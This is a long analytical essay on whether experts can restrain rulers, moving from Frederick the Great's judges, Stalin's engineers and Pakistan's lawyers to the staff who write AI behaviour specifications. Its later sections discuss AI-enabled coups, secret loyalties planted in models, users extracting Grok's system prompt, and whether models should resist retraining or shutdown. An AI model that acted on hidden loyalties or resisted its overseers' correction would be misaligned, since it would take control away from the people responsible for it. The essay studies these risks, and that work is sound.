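Weber used "bureaucracy" to mean administration by full-time, trained officials who have fixed responsibilities, follow general rules and keep written files. In his chapter *Bureaucracy* he wrote that a political master dealing with such officials is always in the position of "a dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is an electorate, a parliament, a president or a king. An absolute king was in one way the weakest of these, because he learned about his own country only from his officials, while a king with a parliament also heard other people criticise the officials.

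Officials protect this advantage through secrecy. Weber accepted that diplomats and generals have to keep some secrets, but he thought officials hid much more than their work required. They especially disliked parliamentary inquiries, because members who learned the facts from outsiders had more power over officials.

Weber's most striking example was Frederick the Great, who ruled Prussia from 1740 to 1786. Frederick issued several angry decrees to abolish serfdom, the system that tied peasants to a lord's estate. According to Weber, nothing came of them because officials ignored them as a dilettante's passing ideas.

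But Weber also gave strong reasons to doubt that experts can control a ruler. Officials will work for anyone who gains control of the top posts. An invading army only has to replace the most senior officials, and the rest carry on because everyone, including the enemy, needs them to. Bismarck, the German chancellor, had spent years making his ministers depend completely on him. When he resigned, he was surprised to see them keep running their departments as if nobody important had left.

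Weber also did not think that people gain power by being indispensable. Slaves had no power, even where they did most of the work and were therefore indispensable. An official who resists is easy to replace, because other people want his job. Only those with money of their own can afford to lose their posts, so a ruler gains power by recruiting people without property. He can also put several experts on a council and use each to check the others, much as James used Bacon and Ellesmere against Coke.

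These two groups of remarks seem to conflict because they describe different kinds of resistance. An official who quietly lets a decree lapse fully uses his superior knowledge, since the ruler may not find out for years. If he refuses openly, he loses that advantage, because the ruler then knows whom to dismiss. Judges can seldom resist quietly, because they give their decisions in public.

### Five conditions for restraint

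Weber did not list the conditions under which experts can restrain a ruler, but his arguments suggest five:

1. The ruler needs the work. Nobody can put pressure on him by withholding something he can do without.
2. He can neither do the work himself nor check it. Otherwise the officials' knowledge gives them no advantage over him.
3. He cannot replace the people who do it. This was Weber's objection to relying on indispensability, since a ruler may need officials in general without needing any particular one.
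4. Those people hold together. If some of them will do what the others refuse to do, the ruler can simply turn to them.
5. Outsiders with some power of their own support them. Weber thought that officials could permanently block a monarch only if they belonged to a social group whose support he needed.

Coke's argument about artificial reason covered only part of the second condition, whether the king could do the work himself.

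### A miller, some carp ponds and the king of Prussia

Frederick the Great's decrees on serfdom came to nothing, but he was able to impose his will on his judges. Christian Arnold ran a water mill near Pommerzig, in what is now western Poland, and paid rent for it to a nobleman named Schmettau. According to Arnold and his wife Rosine, from 1770 another nobleman, Gersdorf, diverted the stream into his new carp ponds, so that the mill could hardly work in summer. They stopped paying rent. Schmettau sued them in his own manorial court, which auctioned the mill in 1778. The Arnolds also lost in the provincial court, which held that Schmettau was not responsible for Gersdorf's actions, and in the Kammergericht, the appeal court in Berlin.

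They had been petitioning the king since 1775. In August 1779 Frederick sent a colonel and a member of the provincial court to investigate. The two men could not agree, so each wrote his own report. The lawyer thought the courts were right, but Frederick believed the colonel, who sided with the miller.

On 11 December Frederick summoned three judges of the Kammergericht and Maximilian von Fürst, the head of the Prussian judiciary. He reversed their decision, dismissed Fürst on the spot and sent the judges to prison. In a statement for the newspapers, he said that an unjust court was worse than a gang of thieves, because people could at least protect themselves against thieves.

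Frederick wanted the judges' own colleagues to convict them, and told the criminal panel of the Kammergericht what the minimum sentence should be. The panel investigated and found "nothing blameworthy or criminal". Frederick ordered Karl von Zedlitz, a minister of justice, to have the judges sentenced anyway, but Zedlitz refused. On 1 January 1780 Frederick himself sentenced six judges from the three courts to a year in prison each and made them compensate the Arnolds, who got their mill back.

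The Prussian lawyers were much more united than the English judges had been in 1616, but this did not save the six men. Frederick could overturn a single judgment without the judges' help, even though he needed them to run his courts. The lawyers' unity may have protected the colleagues who stood up for the six, since Frederick punished neither Zedlitz nor the criminal panel.

Outside support did not help much either. Berlin society sided with the judges, and Splice Today's *A Prussian Legal Tangle* describes a stream of visitors bringing them food and drink in prison. But they had no vote to withhold and no parliament to complain to. Abroad, people admired Frederick for defending a poor man against noblemen, and Catherine the Great sent his statement to her senate. Frederick released the judges after nine months.

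He had more trouble with serfdom because ending it would have taken years of work by officials all over the kingdom, and he could not watch them all. To overrule a court, he needed only a few obedient men and a prison. Weber's explanation may also overstate the role of expertise. Landowners stood to lose their peasants' labour, and many officials came from landowning families, so they had reason to ignore the decrees even if the king had known as much as they did.

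Frederick's view of justice was close to James's. He thought the judges had used legal forms to avoid doing what was plainly fair. Kuhli (2013), in *Power and Law in Enlightened Absolutism*, says Frederick's accusation later turned out to be wrong, although scholars still argue about who had the better case in the water dispute. In 1786 his nephew and successor, Frederick William II, restored the judges to their posts and repaid their losses. He tactfully blamed incorrect reports rather than his uncle.

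The case also led Prussia to rewrite its law. Frederick at first wanted only better judges, but Johann von Carmer, who replaced Fürst, persuaded him that the law itself needed reform. A civil servant named Carl Gottlieb Svarez did most of the drafting. So although Frederick had just imprisoned his judges for being too legalistic, he depended on other lawyers to write a code of some 19,000 articles.

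Svarez tried to limit royal interference. He thought a king's ruling in a pending lawsuit should not be binding, partly because nobody could expect a monarch to know every legal rule. Coke claimed to have made a similar argument to James. Under the version of the code published in 1791, such rulings would have created no rights or duties in civil cases. But Frederick William suspended the code before it took effect, and the final version of 1794 left the clause out.

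Kuhli points out that the clause would not have stopped a determined king anyway. A court could ask him to reconsider, but it had to obey him. If he refused, the losing party had to wait for the next king and try again. The code of 1791 also restricted the judges by giving a law commission the sole power to decide what an unclear rule covered. James had complained that the English judges kept that power to themselves.

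### Stalin's engineers

Unlike Frederick, who had plenty of lawyers to choose from, Stalin had far too few engineers. When the Soviet government began its first five-year plan, a programme of rapid industrialisation, in 1928, it had about 15,000 experienced engineers, most of whom had started their careers before the 1917 revolution. Vidumsky (2011), in *From Inzhener to ITR*, describes a "crippling shortage". Some of these engineers, such as the mining specialist Peter Palchinsky, thought that engineers should help decide economic policy.

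The same year, the government put 53 people, most of them engineers, on trial for sabotage in the coal-mining town of Shakhty. The prosecution relied on confessions, but according to the encyclopedia article *Shakhty Trial*, 23 defendants insisted they were innocent and a few others withdrew their confessions in court. The judges convicted all but four, and the state executed five. Estimates of the number of engineers arrested between 1928 and 1932 range from 2,000 to 7,000. If most of them belonged to the older generation, the state arrested between an eighth and nearly half of the people it most needed.

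A second show trial opened on 25 November 1930 and lasted less than two weeks. The eight defendants included Leonid Ramzin, who directed an institute of thermal engineering, and several senior economic planners. The prosecution accused them of forming a secret "Industrial Party" to overthrow the government. According to Bibliotekar.ru, they confessed to choosing a future cabinet that included Palchinsky, whom the state had already shot in 1929. The prosecution also charged them over their professional work, alleging that they had defended ideas about the five-year plan that would slow growth and cause a crisis.

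*Wreckers On Trial*, a pro-Soviet book published in English in 1931, called this "planned wrecking" and presented it as a new kind of crime. Earlier saboteurs had damaged mines and factories, but these men had supposedly done their damage by drawing up bad plans. Such a crime can look the same as cautious advice. An engineer who says that a steelworks will take four years to build instead of two may be right, mistaken or disloyal, and a ruler who cannot check his figures cannot tell which. Weber thought that a ruler's ignorance gave his experts an advantage, but it can also make him suspect them of treason.

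Historians disagree about why Stalin attacked engineers he needed so badly. Vidumsky reviews the two main explanations. Sheila Fitzpatrick argues that Stalin wanted to stir up class conflict and promote workers into positions of authority. Kendall Bailes puts more weight on the struggle inside the Communist Party, in which Stalin could damage moderate rivals such as Alexei Rykov by linking them with alleged traitors. Bailes also thinks Stalin wanted to discourage engineers from hoping for government by technical experts, but Vidumsky doubts that Stalin ever took that threat seriously. If Vidumsky is right, Stalin attacked the engineers mainly because they were convenient victims in a quarrel between politicians, rather than because they opposed him.

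The engineers' best-placed sympathisers could not protect them. Rykov, the nominal head of the government, opposed the arrests, but he was also one of the people Stalin wanted to discredit, so his sympathy may have made the engineers more useful as defendants.

Meanwhile the state trained replacements by recruiting workers and their children into technical schools, which produced about 60,000 engineers during the plan, four for every engineer of the older generation. Most had a hurried and very narrow education, and the general level of skill fell. The historian Loren Graham has suggested that the engineers' loss of authority may have contributed to the stagnation of the Soviet economy decades later. Stalin could not have replaced the old engineers in 1928, but he had done so by 1933 because he was willing to wait and accept worse work.

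He called off the campaign in 1931, and the government began offering engineers better pay, higher status and a more comfortable life. The shortage was probably part of the reason, but it did not give engineers a say in policy. They needed the planners' approval even for minor innovations, and the older men who had survived stopped criticising the party in public. This fits Weber's point about indispensability, since the state needed the engineers throughout and still made all the important decisions.

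### Pakistan's lawyers take to the streets

In Pakistan, by contrast, lawyers and judges defied two presidents and eventually won. On 9 March 2007 General Pervez Musharraf, the military president, summoned Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry and told him to resign. Chaudhry refused, and Musharraf suspended him for alleged misuse of office. Human Rights Watch says the real reason was the Supreme Court's growing independence.

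Lawyers from across the political spectrum began protesting at once, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Pakistani lawyers protect constitution and reinstate judges*. Security forces beat them, and 42 people died in political violence on 12 May. In July the Supreme Court reinstated Chaudhry. For about three months, the judges seemed to have restrained Musharraf by legal means alone.

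In November, a few days before the court could rule on whether his recent re-election as president was legal, Musharraf declared a state of emergency and told the judges to accept it. ICNC's *Pakistan's Lawyers Movement (2007-2009)* (2016) records that about two-thirds of the country's 97 senior judges refused. Musharraf removed Chaudhry and others from office. The judges' refusal was unusual because Pakistan's judges had traditionally approved military takeovers, according to the Centre for Research and Security Studies' *Pakistan's Justice Revolution*.

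Even so, some sixty judges could not stop Musharraf by refusing, because the others stayed and the courts had a new chief justice. Musharraf left office in 2008. His elected successor, Asif Ali Zardari, promised to bring the judges back but kept putting it off. Chaudhry was out of office for sixteen months, and throughout that time both presidents had enough people willing to serve as judges.

Zardari gave way in March 2009, when the lawyers set out on a "long march" to the capital, Islamabad. The Global Nonviolent Action Database puts their supporters in the hundreds of thousands. International Viewpoint's *Long March to Victory* describes how political parties from the religious right to the far left had joined the lawyers' earlier protests. The former prime minister Nawaz Sharif now brought in his large party. Before the marchers arrived, the army chief intervened and promised Sharif that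 the judges would return. On 16 March the prime minister announced that Chaudhry would be chief justice again. He also ordered the release of everyone arrested during the march, according to JURIST's *Pakistan lawyers, supporters welcome Chaudhry reinstatement* (2009).

News reports differ on how many other judges returned with him. Global Issues' *Hopes Pinned on Reinstated Justices* (2009), a corrected report, gives 23, and The Independent gives nine. The Independent also reports that the government promised to seek a review of a recent Supreme Court decision that had led to the suspension of the Punjab government, headed by Sharif's brother. Sharif, the lawyers' most powerful ally, therefore had his own dispute with the court as it then was.

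The lawyers won because a large party, a huge crowd and finally the army put pressure on Zardari, not because the government could not manage without their knowledge. Their training still helped, because they could explain exactly why the dismissals were unlawful. JURIST's *Pakistan high court releases judgment on reinstatement of ousted chief justice* (2009) notes that Chaudhry maintained throughout that he was still chief justice under the constitution. This legal case gave people who agreed about little else a single demand that the government could either meet or refuse.

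The table sets the three cases against the five conditions.

| | Prussia, 1779–80 | Soviet Union, 1928–31 | Pakistan, 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the ruler need the work? | Yes, but not to overturn one judgment | Yes, urgently | Yes |
| Could he do it or check it? | He decided the case himself and relied on a colonel's report | Hardly at all | He could not rule on his own election, but he could ask other judges |
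| Could he replace the experts? | Yes | Only slowly, and with less skilled people | Yes, with judges who accepted the emergency |
| Did they hold together? | Yes | No | About two-thirds of the senior judges did |
| Did outsiders support them? | Yes, but without any power over the king | Only politicians whom Stalin was attacking | Yes, including a large party and eventually the army chief |
| Result | Six judges imprisoned, then rehabilitated in 1786 | Engineers lost their authority | Judges reinstated |

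Of the groups in the table, the Soviet engineers had the strongest monopoly of knowledge and suffered the worst defeat. The Pakistani judges had a weak monopoly, since other qualified people were available, but they had by far the strongest allies.

### When lawyers defend political freedom

The social scientists Terence Halliday, Lucien Karpik and Malcolm Feeley led a larger study of this question, *The Legal Complex in Struggles for Political Liberalism* (2007), which used sixteen case studies from four regions of the world to test whether lawyers do more than follow the market for their services. Their study uses the term "legal complex" for everyone who works with the law, including judges, barristers, government lawyers and law professors, when they act together on some issue.

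Lawyers often resist rulers, but for a limited set of causes. *Rescaling the Legal Complex* (Lohne, 2025) reviews four books on this subject, which show lawyers repeatedly leading the defence of independent courts, fair trials, free speech and property rights. They have been much less willing to fight for the right to vote or for social rights. Halliday argues that this is because wider causes split the profession. Once lawyers disagree among themselves, they lose their claim to speak as technical authorities and become one more interest group. If so, experts are most likely to hold together when a ruler threatens the rules of their own work, as Musharraf did.

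One of the books compares former British colonies, which inherited similar legal systems. It classes India and Namibia as liberal, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Sudan as despotic, and Pakistan, Zambia and Malaysia as volatile. Lawyers in all these countries worked in a tradition that owed something to Coke, so legal training alone cannot explain why some governments accepted limits and others did not.

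A large and wealthy legal profession is not enough either. Richard Abel studied how American lawyers responded to the detention and torture of terrorism suspects after the attacks of September 2001. He concluded that they "could do little to protect political liberalism" against a determined president and a legislature that either helped him or ignored what he was doing. The administration's own lawyers supplied legal grounds for what it wanted to do. Lohne adds that almost two decades later the United States was still holding people unlawfully at Guantánamo Bay.

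The Nordic countries are a problem for the theory. They rank near the top internationally for democracy and the rule of law, but their lawyers hardly ever fought for either as an organised profession. Lawyers there were poorly organised until well into the nineteenth century, after much of the progress towards both had been made. Part of the credit seems to belong to landed families influenced by the Enlightenment, wealthy peasants and leading Lutheran clergy.

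Mikael Madsen, who contributed to the Nordic volume, thinks that lawyers in the Nordic countries had no need to protest because so many of them already worked inside the state. They could shape policy from important posts as civil servants, members of parliament and professors. This is plausible and fits Weber's picture of officials who get their way without open conflict. But it makes the theory hard to test, because both protest and silence by lawyers can count as evidence of their influence.

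### How far three cases can go

The Prussian, Soviet and Pakistani cases are well known because they were dramatic, which makes them a poor sample. If a minister drops a plan because his engineers tell him the dam will burst, historians have no trial or march to write about. Such quiet restraint may be common, and a list of famous confrontations would miss nearly all of it.

Three cases are also too few to show which of the five conditions matters most. Strong outside support distinguishes Pakistan from the other two, but so do competitive elections, several organised parties and a change of president halfway through. The experts also differed, since judges hold an office and others have a duty to obey their orders, while the Soviet engineers had only their knowledge and their jobs.

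The argument also risks being circular if we call the Pakistani lawyers' allies powerful because they won, and the Berlin judges' visitors powerless because the king ignored them. To predict an outcome, one would have to measure support beforehand, for example by asking whether the allies controlled votes, tax money or soldiers. By that test, the allies in Islamabad were still stronger than the visitors in Berlin, since Sharif led a large party and the visitors to the prison brought only food and drink.

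The results also depend on the date at which each outcome is assessed. The Prussian judges had lost in 1780 but had their posts back by the end of 1786. A study of Pakistan that ended in 2008 would have counted Chaudhry as defeated.

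## Could the staff who specify AI behaviour restrain those who command it?

Some AI companies now employ people to decide and write down how their models should behave. Unlike the Pakistani judges, these people hold no public office. They have only their knowledge and their jobs, as Stalin's engineers did. But their work affects what a model will do for a general, a president or the company's own chief executive, so their refusal might matter a good deal.

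Staff who specify AI behaviour could end up resisting either their company's leaders or the state. The leaders hire them and can dismiss them. The state cannot usually dismiss them, but it can regulate the company, stop buying from it or punish it. Staff may have their leaders' support when they defy the state, but they need outside help to defy the leaders themselves.

### The documents and their authors

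A behaviour specification is a document in which an AI company states how its models should act. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec and first published it in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's hard rules come first, and neither the businesses that build on the model nor the people who use it can override them. For example, the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb. Other rules are defaults, which can be overridden. The model should not normally be abusive, but if a user asks it to mock him, it should generally do so.

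The Model Spec also contains worked examples, including one in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant is meant to supply the plan without first asking the user to justify the business.

Anthropic wrote what it calls a constitution for its model, Claude. The document is about 20,000 words long, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on law and AI. Earlier versions listed separate rules, and the current one also gives reasons for its principles. *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (InfoQ, 2026) describes this as a way to help Claude deal with new situations.

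At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and a group from many departments approves the final text. OpenAI does not say who, if anyone, decides when that group disagrees.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, followed by Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes Askell as a member of the technical staff, but Olah and Kaplan are co-founders of Anthropic. Some of the people who specify Claude's behaviour therefore also command it, which makes a simple contest between staff and leaders less likely at Anthropic than the word "staff" suggests.

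A specification changes a model only if the company trains the model on it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude itself produces much of the training material. Suppose that the company wants its next model to be honest without being unkind. The process might go like this:

1. Claude reads the constitution and invents a conversation in which a user proudly shows it a weak poem.
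2. It writes several replies, some flattering, some harsh and some both honest and kind.
3. It ranks the replies by how well they fit the constitution.
4. The company trains the next model to imitate the good replies (supervised learning) and rewards it for producing replies of the kind that ranked highly (reinforcement learning).

After many thousands of such examples, the new model should answer honestly without looking anything up. The practical meaning of "honest" depends partly on how the older model interpreted the word when it ranked the replies.

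### How much of the work is artificial reason?

Neither company's document mentions Coke, and the comparison with artificial reason is new here. It fits some of the work better than the rest.

Any educated person can read a specification and object to a rule in it, and OpenAI says that public criticism has led to many changes. Getting a model to follow the specification is much harder. OpenAI calls this work "both an art and an active area of research" and admits that its current models do not fully follow the document. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then go wrong in a situation that the training did not cover. Honesty, refusals and personality may each need a different method.

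Hale described legal skill as ordinary reason long exercised on one subject, and his description applies quite well to specifying AI behaviour. Someone who has watched many models misread an instruction can probably guess where the next one will, even if she cannot fully explain the guess. Choosing examples takes similar judgment. OpenAI prefers a few hard cases near an important boundary to a long list of easy ones, and Coke's fellow students at the Inns also learned from invented cases.

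OpenAI also says that nobody can keep all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences in mind at once. Coke said much the same about English law, but he credited many generations with refining it, and the AI companies have had none. Anthropic has used its method on Claude since 2023, so its most experienced practitioners have done this work for less than half the time a student at the Inns of Court took to become a barrister. They cannot yet have inherited much wisdom from predecessors. Both companies' documents have prompted comparisons with case law, in which rulings on particular cases gradually fill out a general text, but nobody has yet built up many such rulings.

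Some of the decisions do not depend on skill. OpenAI accepts that intelligence alone cannot show which trade-offs to make when people disagree about ethics. Whether a model should help an army choose targets without human approval is one such decision. Hobbes said of Coke that wisdom does not confer authority, and the same applies to the staff, who may know better than anyone how to train a model to refuse.

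### Seven hundred signatures

The clearest display of staff power at an AI company came at OpenAI in November 2023. On 17 November the board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and the staff could not overrule it, but by 22 November he was set to return and most of the directors had agreed to leave.

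All five conditions for restraint drawn from Weber were present. The board needed the employees, could neither do their work nor replace them in a week, and faced almost all of them at once. Their threat was believable because Microsoft could pay their salaries. Few groups of experts have been in such a strong position, and the English judges of 1616 certainly were not.

But the employees used this strength to restore a chief executive whom the board had tried to remove. The board controlled a non-profit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity, and supervising Altman was its job. The letter therefore weakened a restraint on the company's leader. It also was not about how a model should behave, and the signatories came from the whole company, not only from the teams that shape its models. Many of them had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about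 $86 billion.

A smaller protest at the same company had much less effect. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned and said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike had as much relevant expertise as almost anyone who signed the 2023 letter, but he did not have 700 colleagues leaving with him.

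### Grok's instructions

In 2025, people at xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk, changed a model's behaviour without retraining it. They edited the system prompt, a text the company places before each conversation, which the model takes into account when it answers. Training is slow, but anyone with access can change a prompt in minutes.

In February 2025 users discovered that the prompt for Grok, xAI's model, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects. xAI said somebody had again altered the prompt without authorization, promised a stricter review of changes and began to publish its prompts.

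The change in July was official. Musk had complained in June that Grok repeated what the established news media said, and had promised to fix it. xAI then added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line and apologised, though it mostly blamed old instructions that a software update had accidentally restored.

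If anybody at xAI objected to the July instruction beforehand, the objection did not stop it. The company also did not need a specialist to write the instruction, because it was a sentence of plain English. This seriously limits the power of specification staff, because even if they refuse to help train a model, someone else can type an order to it.

Whoever wrote those instructions could change what Grok said but could not predict how far the change would go. A leader who cares about his product has a reason to listen to people who can predict such effects better. That reason is weaker for a leader who wants a particular political answer and doesn't mind some embarrassment, much as Stalin accepted worse engineering in return for obedient engineers.

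Outsiders did more than staff to correct Grok. Users exposed the February instruction by getting the model to reveal its prompt, and the public reaction in July was too strong to ignore. Both depended on people seeing what Grok was doing. Outsiders would have found it much harder to discover an instruction given to a model used only inside the company or a government department.

### The Pentagon and Claude

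Anthropic's dispute with the US government is a better test of resistance to the state. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (now titled Secretary of War), told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed in detail. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, but it refused.

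On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department also cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

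The refusal came from the company and its chief executive, over the terms of a contract, so it shows little about whether the staff who wrote the constitution could resist Amodei. But the government's case soon turned to the work those staff do. An official memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", the weights being the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. It also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

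The company also said that it had no back door and no remote "kill switch". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas was willing to leave the kill switch aside, but said the Pentagon still had a concern because "The model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer put more weight on trust and spoke of a real prospect of "new red lines".

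On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Although Anthropic has no kill switch, it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department could not keep using old versions for ever.

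The majority had described the dependence that is supposed to give experts their power. A customer who needs each new version has to accept the choices that went into it, or at least cannot easily tell what they were. Weber thought this kind of dependence left a political master at his officials' mercy, but the court treated it as a good reason for the master to change suppliers. Soviet prosecutors had reasoned from a similar suspicion, since Stalin could not check his engineers' figures either. They had to invent a motive for the engineers, whereas under the appeals court's reading the US government does not need to show that its supplier has one.

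Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her objection that, on the majority's view, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable becomes a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson's point does not depend on its interests. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

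Another court had reached a different result a month earlier. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the second designation in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that the court found unlawful retaliation. The appeals court said it did not dispute that decision under the narrower statute, but that the broader statute was a separate matter.

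Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. An assessment of the outcome made now could therefore prove wrong, as did one of Pakistan's judges made in 2008.

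So far, Anthropic has kept its two restrictions and lost the department's business. Coke was in a rather similar position in November 1616, when he had not promised to obey and had been replaced. Anthropic's refusal stopped the department from using Claude for the two prohibited purposes, but the department could still pursue either one with another company's model.

The refusal attracted support. The court's docket lists briefs for Anthropic from retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Specialists at rival companies publicly sided with a competitor, but their signatures did not bind their employers, which could still sell to the Pentagon.

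The state has other ways to influence a specification. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, describe a broad federal effort to shape the values that models express, through executive orders, purchasing rules, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. They argue that attempts to regulate the contents of specifications conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That protection may shield a company from the government, but it doesn't help an employee whose own chief executive wants to rewrite the document.

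### When the model can do the experts' work

James I had no machine that had read every Year Book, but AI companies are building something close to that for their own fields. Claude's constitution already lists several Claude models among its authors, and Claude produces and ranks the examples used to train Claude to follow it. If the staff who now supervise this work walked out, leaders determined to continue would still have a capable AI to help them.

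*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a more general argument about the loss of human leverage. Its starting point, in the words of its summary, is that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". A ruler who wants to seize or abuse power needs soldiers, officials and engineers. Some of them may refuse, and fear of refusal may discourage him from trying. AI that surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could do the work of these people. If it also obeyed him without question, he would no longer have to persuade anyone to help.

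They add two dangers. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appeared to serve everyone but served one person. A few senior people could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are most likely to attempt such a coup, so their argument covers both of the rulers considered here.

The argument depends heavily on the AI obeying, and a behaviour specification is supposed to settle whether it will. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares Claude with the many people whose cooperation such attempts have needed in the past. If the training works, the staff can give the model some of their own power to refuse, which would remain there after they had lost their jobs.

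This protection has two large gaps. The constitution covers Anthropic's main, generally available models but not every specialised one. It also tells Claude not to resist legitimate decisions by Anthropic to retrain it or shut it down. That rule has good reasons behind it, since a model with bad values ought to be correctable. But it also means that leaders who controlled the training could replace a model that refused with one that did not, and stopping them would again depend on people.

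Secret loyalties raise a different worry, because the staff who train a model are well placed to insert them. An engineer who distrusts her chief executive might be tempted to make the model loyal to her own idea of the public good. Davidson and colleagues want companies to audit their models for secret loyalties, and these audits would have to check the staff as well as their leaders. They also recommend enforcing rules against misuse, widening access to the most advanced systems and having governments buy from several independent suppliers. Buying from several suppliers would protect a government from a single company, but it would also help that government do without any supplier that refused.

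Specification work may be harder for models to take over than some other kinds of work. OpenAI points out that in subjects with objective standards of success, such as mathematics, intelligence can often replace detailed rules. People disagree much more about how a model should behave. OpenAI concludes that even far more capable models will need a public text that people can debate and revise. This is a company's argument for its own document, though, not a test of what models can do.

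Someone also has to notice when a plausible answer is wrong. A model that has misunderstood part of the constitution may rank the examples badly, and unless somebody checks its rankings, the mistake could pass into the next model.

Still, models are improving. OpenAI wrote some of its rules to help models that could not work out the right behaviour for themselves, and it says that this need is shrinking. A leader might also accept worse results to avoid arguing with anyone. The staff still have part of their monopoly, but they would be unwise to count on keeping it for long.

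### Do the five conditions hold?

The table applies the conditions to each ruler. The third column draws only on the United States.

| Condition | Against the company's leadership | Against the state |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler needs the work | Yes, if the company wants a model that behaves reliably | Yes, but it can buy from more than one company |
| He can neither do it nor check it | Only partly, since some leaders are researchers and anyone with access can edit a prompt | Largely, since the government itself complained that Claude was unpredictable |
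| He cannot replace the people | True of a whole workforce for a short time, but not of a few specialists | No, since the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude |
| The experts hold together | They did at OpenAI in 2023, over who should lead the company | Some staff at rival companies supported Anthropic, but without binding their employers |
| Outsiders with power support them | Microsoft did in 2023 | One court sided with Anthropic and another with the government |

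Both rulers can escape restraint most easily by replacing the people who restrain them, and automation could make that easier. The Pentagon still needed Claude for a while, and expected Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months even while barring other contractors from using it. But a state with several suppliers can do roughly what James did with his lawyers and find one that agrees with it.

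Specification staff's ability to stay united may be easier to improve. According to Halliday, lawyers unite most readily over the rules of their own work. They also have bar associations, shared training and a common idea of what a judge must not do. Specification staff have hardly any of this. They have no professional body that could expel a member for training a model to deceive the public, and no oath like the one the twelve judges cited to James. An employee who refuses such an order today can appeal to her conscience and perhaps to the company's published document, but not to a recognised duty that her replacement would share.

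### By what right?

Even if these weaknesses disappeared and a few dozen specialists could block any change to a model's behaviour, many people would still object that nobody had elected them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, denied that Claude's constitution was a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it. James made much the same complaint about his judges.

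The objection seems strongest on military questions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Unlike the president and Congress, Amodei and Askell do not answer to voters.

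This is a strong argument against letting a company decide what the army may do, but a much weaker one against letting the company or an employee decline to take part. A pacifist engineer would need a public mandate to forbid everyone else to design a missile, but not to refuse to design it herself. Coke's case against James has the same weak point, because Coke went from saying that the judges were fit to decide lawsuits to saying that the king could not decide them.

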